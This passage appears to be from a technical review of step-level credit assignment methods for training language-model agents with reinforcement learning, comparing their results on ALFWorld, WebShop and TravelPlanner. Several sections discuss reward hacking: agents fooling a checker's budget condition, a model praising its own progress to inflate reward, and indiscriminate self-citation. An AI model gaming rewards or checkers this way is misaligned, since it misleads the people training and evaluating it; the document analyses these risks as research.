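Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, found a way to calculate the ratio without asking the model. If the same action always has the same result, and the chance of success depends only on the current state, the ratio equals

chance of success after the action ÷ chance of success before it.

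In the kitchen example, the ratio for the fridge is 0.75 ÷ 0.5 = 1.5, as before. GraphHCA merges all the attempts in a group into one map of states, records the share of attempts that took each route, and works back from the endings to estimate the chance of success from each state. A step's credit is the difference between the logarithms of the chances before and after the step. GraphHCA then rescales the credits among the actions taken from the same state.

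The one attempt that opened the fridge but failed now gets positive credit for opening it, and the attempt that opened the drawer and succeeded by luck gets negative credit. GRPO would do the opposite, and so would GiGPO, because it compares the outcomes of individual attempts rather than the average outcome of all attempts that took the same route.

GraphHCA uses the difference between the scores of two states, a form that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 does not change the optimal policy. Here the scores come from the attempts themselves. The 1999 guarantee doesn't carry over directly, because GraphHCA rescales the differences before adding them to GRPO's advantage. But the credit comes only from outcomes, so GraphHCA, like GiGPO, redistributes the original reward. Its weak point is that it merges states with different numbers of steps left. An agent in the kitchen with 2 steps left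 has a worse chance of success than one with 40 left, but the map merges them into one state. A discount that favours shorter routes partly makes up for this.

Zhu and colleagues report that GraphHCA beat GRPO by up to 24.6 points on ALFWorld, and the best other step-level method by up to 4.7 points. GraphHCA also had the highest success rates of the methods they compared on WebShop, with both sizes of language model, and on a small Sokoban puzzle with a model that accepts images. HCAPO was the slowest of the methods they timed, with its extra pass through the model taking about 10 seconds to calculate credit.

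### Tracing credit through the checker

To verify that an agent has booked the right flight, a program has to check that a booking exists, that it is within budget, and that the route is correct. The program then gives the learning method only one number. *VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the results of the individual checks to decide which actions get credit.

Their method splits the checker into its conditions and tracks each one through the attempt. It links an action to a condition only if the record shows that the action changed the relevant fact, revealed it, finalised it or broke a rule. If an attempt did better than its group, the method looks for a small set of conditions whose removal would lower the checker's score. If it did worse, the method looks for conditions whose repair would raise the score. It then adds a limited correction to GRPO's advantage at the linked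 actions only. If an attempt failed because of the budget condition, the action that chose the expensive flight is penalised most, and the searches before it receive only GRPO's usual penalty.

With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, VICT reached 91.0% on ALFWorld and 81.7% on WebShop. Li and colleagues also tested simpler explanations for the gain, including rewarding the agent for each satisfied condition, and report that none was enough to account for it.

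VICT takes its conditions from the checker that defines success and leaves the final reward unchanged, so it adds no proxy of its own. It also has the most explicit safeguards of these methods. Before using a condition, it tests whether the separated conditions reproduce the checker's verdict on ordinary attempts and on deliberately altered ones. If they don't, or if the evidence is ambiguous, it falls back on plain GRPO. These tests show only that the conditions match the checker, which may itself be wrong. If an agent finds a way to satisfy the budget condition without respecting the budget, VICT will assign credit to that exploit.

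Someone also has to break the checker into parts by hand for each type of task. This is practical for a rule-based checker, but Li and colleagues don't claim that it works for an opaque judge, such as a language model that grades answers.

### Credit from the model itself

Agents that search for information can run long enough to fill a language model's context, the amount of text it can take in at once. The usual remedy is to have the model replace its nearly full context with a summary. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) uses this step to assign credit. The model cites the earlier turns that mattered when it writes the summary, and if the attempt succeeds, the cited turns get a larger update than the others.

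Yin and colleagues warn that a model could cite every turn, which would make the citations useless, and that other work has found hacking and instability in models trained on their own feedback. To counter this, they compare attempts at the same question. A search gets an extra boost if at least two successful attempts cite a similar search and no failed one does. It loses its boost if both successful and failed attempts cite it, and it gets a larger penalty if at least two failed attempts cite it and no successful one does.

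The citations are a weak new proxy because they can make an update larger but can't change its direction, which still depends on whether the attempt beat its group. A citation therefore never reinforces a turn in a failed attempt. The comparison only partly corrects for indiscriminate citing, because a turn that matches no other attempt keeps its ordinary boost.

On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that need many searches, Self-Credit improved on the untrained Qwen3 models by 37.0 points at 8 billion parameters and 36.2 at 32 billion. Most of that gain probably comes from reinforcement learning in general. Self-Credit beat the best competing training method by 8.5 points at the smaller size and 5.6 at the larger, which is only about seven and five of the test's 83 questions. It also led by 4.9 points on GAIA and 4.7 on xBench-DeepSearch, two sets of research questions. Yin and colleagues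 found that the stronger penalty for turns shared by several failures was important at every model size they tried.

*Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-Guide, a method in which the model writes a short assessment of its progress before each action. A positive assessment adds 0.1 to the reward, a negative one subtracts 0.1, and a neutral one adds nothing.

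This dense proxy has an obvious loophole. A model that praised itself at all 50 steps of a failed attempt would receive a reward of 5, while success itself is worth 1. The paper acknowledges that the bonus is not potential-based and could pull the agent away from the real task. To limit this, the assessments carry no reward for the first 40 training steps, reach full weight at step 50, and fade out between steps 70 and 80. That leaves little time for a model to discover the loophole, and the success rates suggest that none did. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 96.9% on ALFWorld, compared with 86.7% for GRPO. However, 4.7 points of that 10.2-point gain came from writing the assessments without any reward for them.

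When every attempt in a group fails, Self-Guide can still rank the attempts by the model's own estimate of how well it was doing. The other six methods calculate credit from outcomes, which are identical in this case, so they can't distinguish between the failures, except through GACA's small penalty for invalid commands. Self-Guide can rank failures only because it has a source of reward other than success, which is also why it can be gamed.

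### Comparing the results

The table gives success rates for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. HCAPO's figures at this size come from the VICT paper. GiGPO has two figures on WebShop because the GACA and VICT papers quote different ones.

| Method | Basis for a step's credit | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | outcome of the whole attempt | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| GiGPO | outcomes after the same observation | 86.7% | 67.4% or 65.0% |
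| HCAPO | the model's judgement in hindsight | 87.0% | 68.5% |
| VICT | conditions inside the checker | 91.0% | 81.7% |
| GACA | GRPO's and GiGPO's credit, mixed by surprise | 96.9% | 81.0% |

The gap between GRPO and the other methods is large enough to trust, but the order of the others is not reliable, because most of the figures come from different papers with different set-ups. The GACA paper quotes a later run of GiGPO, with updated software and a four-step window of past observations, that reached 93.3% on ALFWorld, 6.6 points above the original. GRPO scores 77.6% on ALFWorld with the 7-billion model in one set of results and 83.6% in the Self-Guide paper. Differences like these are as large as most of the gains over GiGPO reported for new methods.

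The benchmarks measure success separately from credit, so an agent that earned credit without finishing its tasks would still have a low success rate. An agent that fools the checker would be counted as successful, because ALFWorld and WebShop use the same kind of check for training and testing. More precise credit could make this problem worse. If one attempt in a group succeeds through a loophole, GRPO spreads the reward over all of that attempt's steps, while a method that finds the decisive step reinforces the step that used the loophole.

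### Whether small models need different rewards

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, surveyed 1,547 papers on language-model agents and long tasks. They conclude that a single outcome becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers have responded by creating denser, step-level signals for training and evaluation. They count 130 papers on reinforcement learning for such tasks, many of them about assigning credit, and 37 on supervising the steps directly. They worry most that the signals used to train and evaluate agents may share assumptions about what counts as progress, in which case evaluation would miss mistakes introduced in training.

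The survey also reports, based on one study, that the best reward depends on the size of the model. In that study, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), small models benefited from staged rewards and extra exploration, while larger ones learned faster from simpler dense rewards.

They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on TravelPlanner, where the agent uses search tools to plan a trip. A plan succeeds only if it passes every commonsense check, such as not inventing facts, and meets every requirement of the user, such as the budget. The untrained models almost never succeeded. Wu and colleagues first had them imitate 1,198 successful plans by a stronger model, and then used GRPO with one of four rewards:

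- The success-only reward pays for a fully correct plan.
- The category reward also pays for passing all the checks in either category.
- The dense reward adds up all the partial scores, including the share of checks passed.
- The staged reward starts as the dense reward and changes to the success-only one during training.

| Success rate on 1,000 test tasks | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
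|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation only | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| Success-only reward | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Category reward | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Dense reward | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| Staged reward | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

As the survey says, the staged reward was best for the two smaller models and the dense reward was best for the largest. The best reward beat the success-only reward by only 1.1 and 3.3 points for the smaller models and 1.9 points for the largest. With 1,000 test tasks, the standard error of such a difference is about 2 points, not counting variation between training runs. Wu and colleagues conclude that outcome-only feedback is insufficient for long tasks, but these differences are too small to show that. The clearest result in the table is that the staged reward did worst with the largest model, 5.8 points behind the dense reward and 3.9 behind the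 success-only one.

"Dense" also means something different here than in most of the work on credit assignment. All four rewards score the finished plan and give every step the same credit. Even though it comes at the end, the dense reward scores a near miss higher than a hopeless plan, but it doesn't show which search or booking caused the miss. Wu and colleagues note that they didn't try step-level rewards, so their study provides little evidence about whether step-level credit matters less for larger models.

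The partial scores also led the 3-billion-parameter model to improve mainly on the easier half of the task. With the dense reward, 82.5% of its plans passed every commonsense check, compared with 76.1% under the success-only reward. The share that met all the user's requirements was nearly the same, at 47.6% and 47.7%, so overall success hardly changed.

The evidence on exploration is stronger. With the category reward, two methods designed to explore more raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model from 30.1% to 36.9% and 37.5%. With the dense reward, the same methods lowered the 7-billion-parameter model from 62.8% to about 58%. A plausible reason is that the larger model already succeeded on a fifth of the tasks after imitation training, so most of its groups contained a success to learn from.

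Wu and colleagues then tested the trained models on seven sets of factual questions unrelated to travel. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 41.9% after imitation, 36.7% after training with the dense reward, 38.7% with the success-only reward and 42.9% with the category reward. They attribute the drop with the dense reward to overfitting, since that reward is full of details specific to travel plans. They trained no model larger than 7 billion parameters and say it is an open question how their advice applies to much larger ones.
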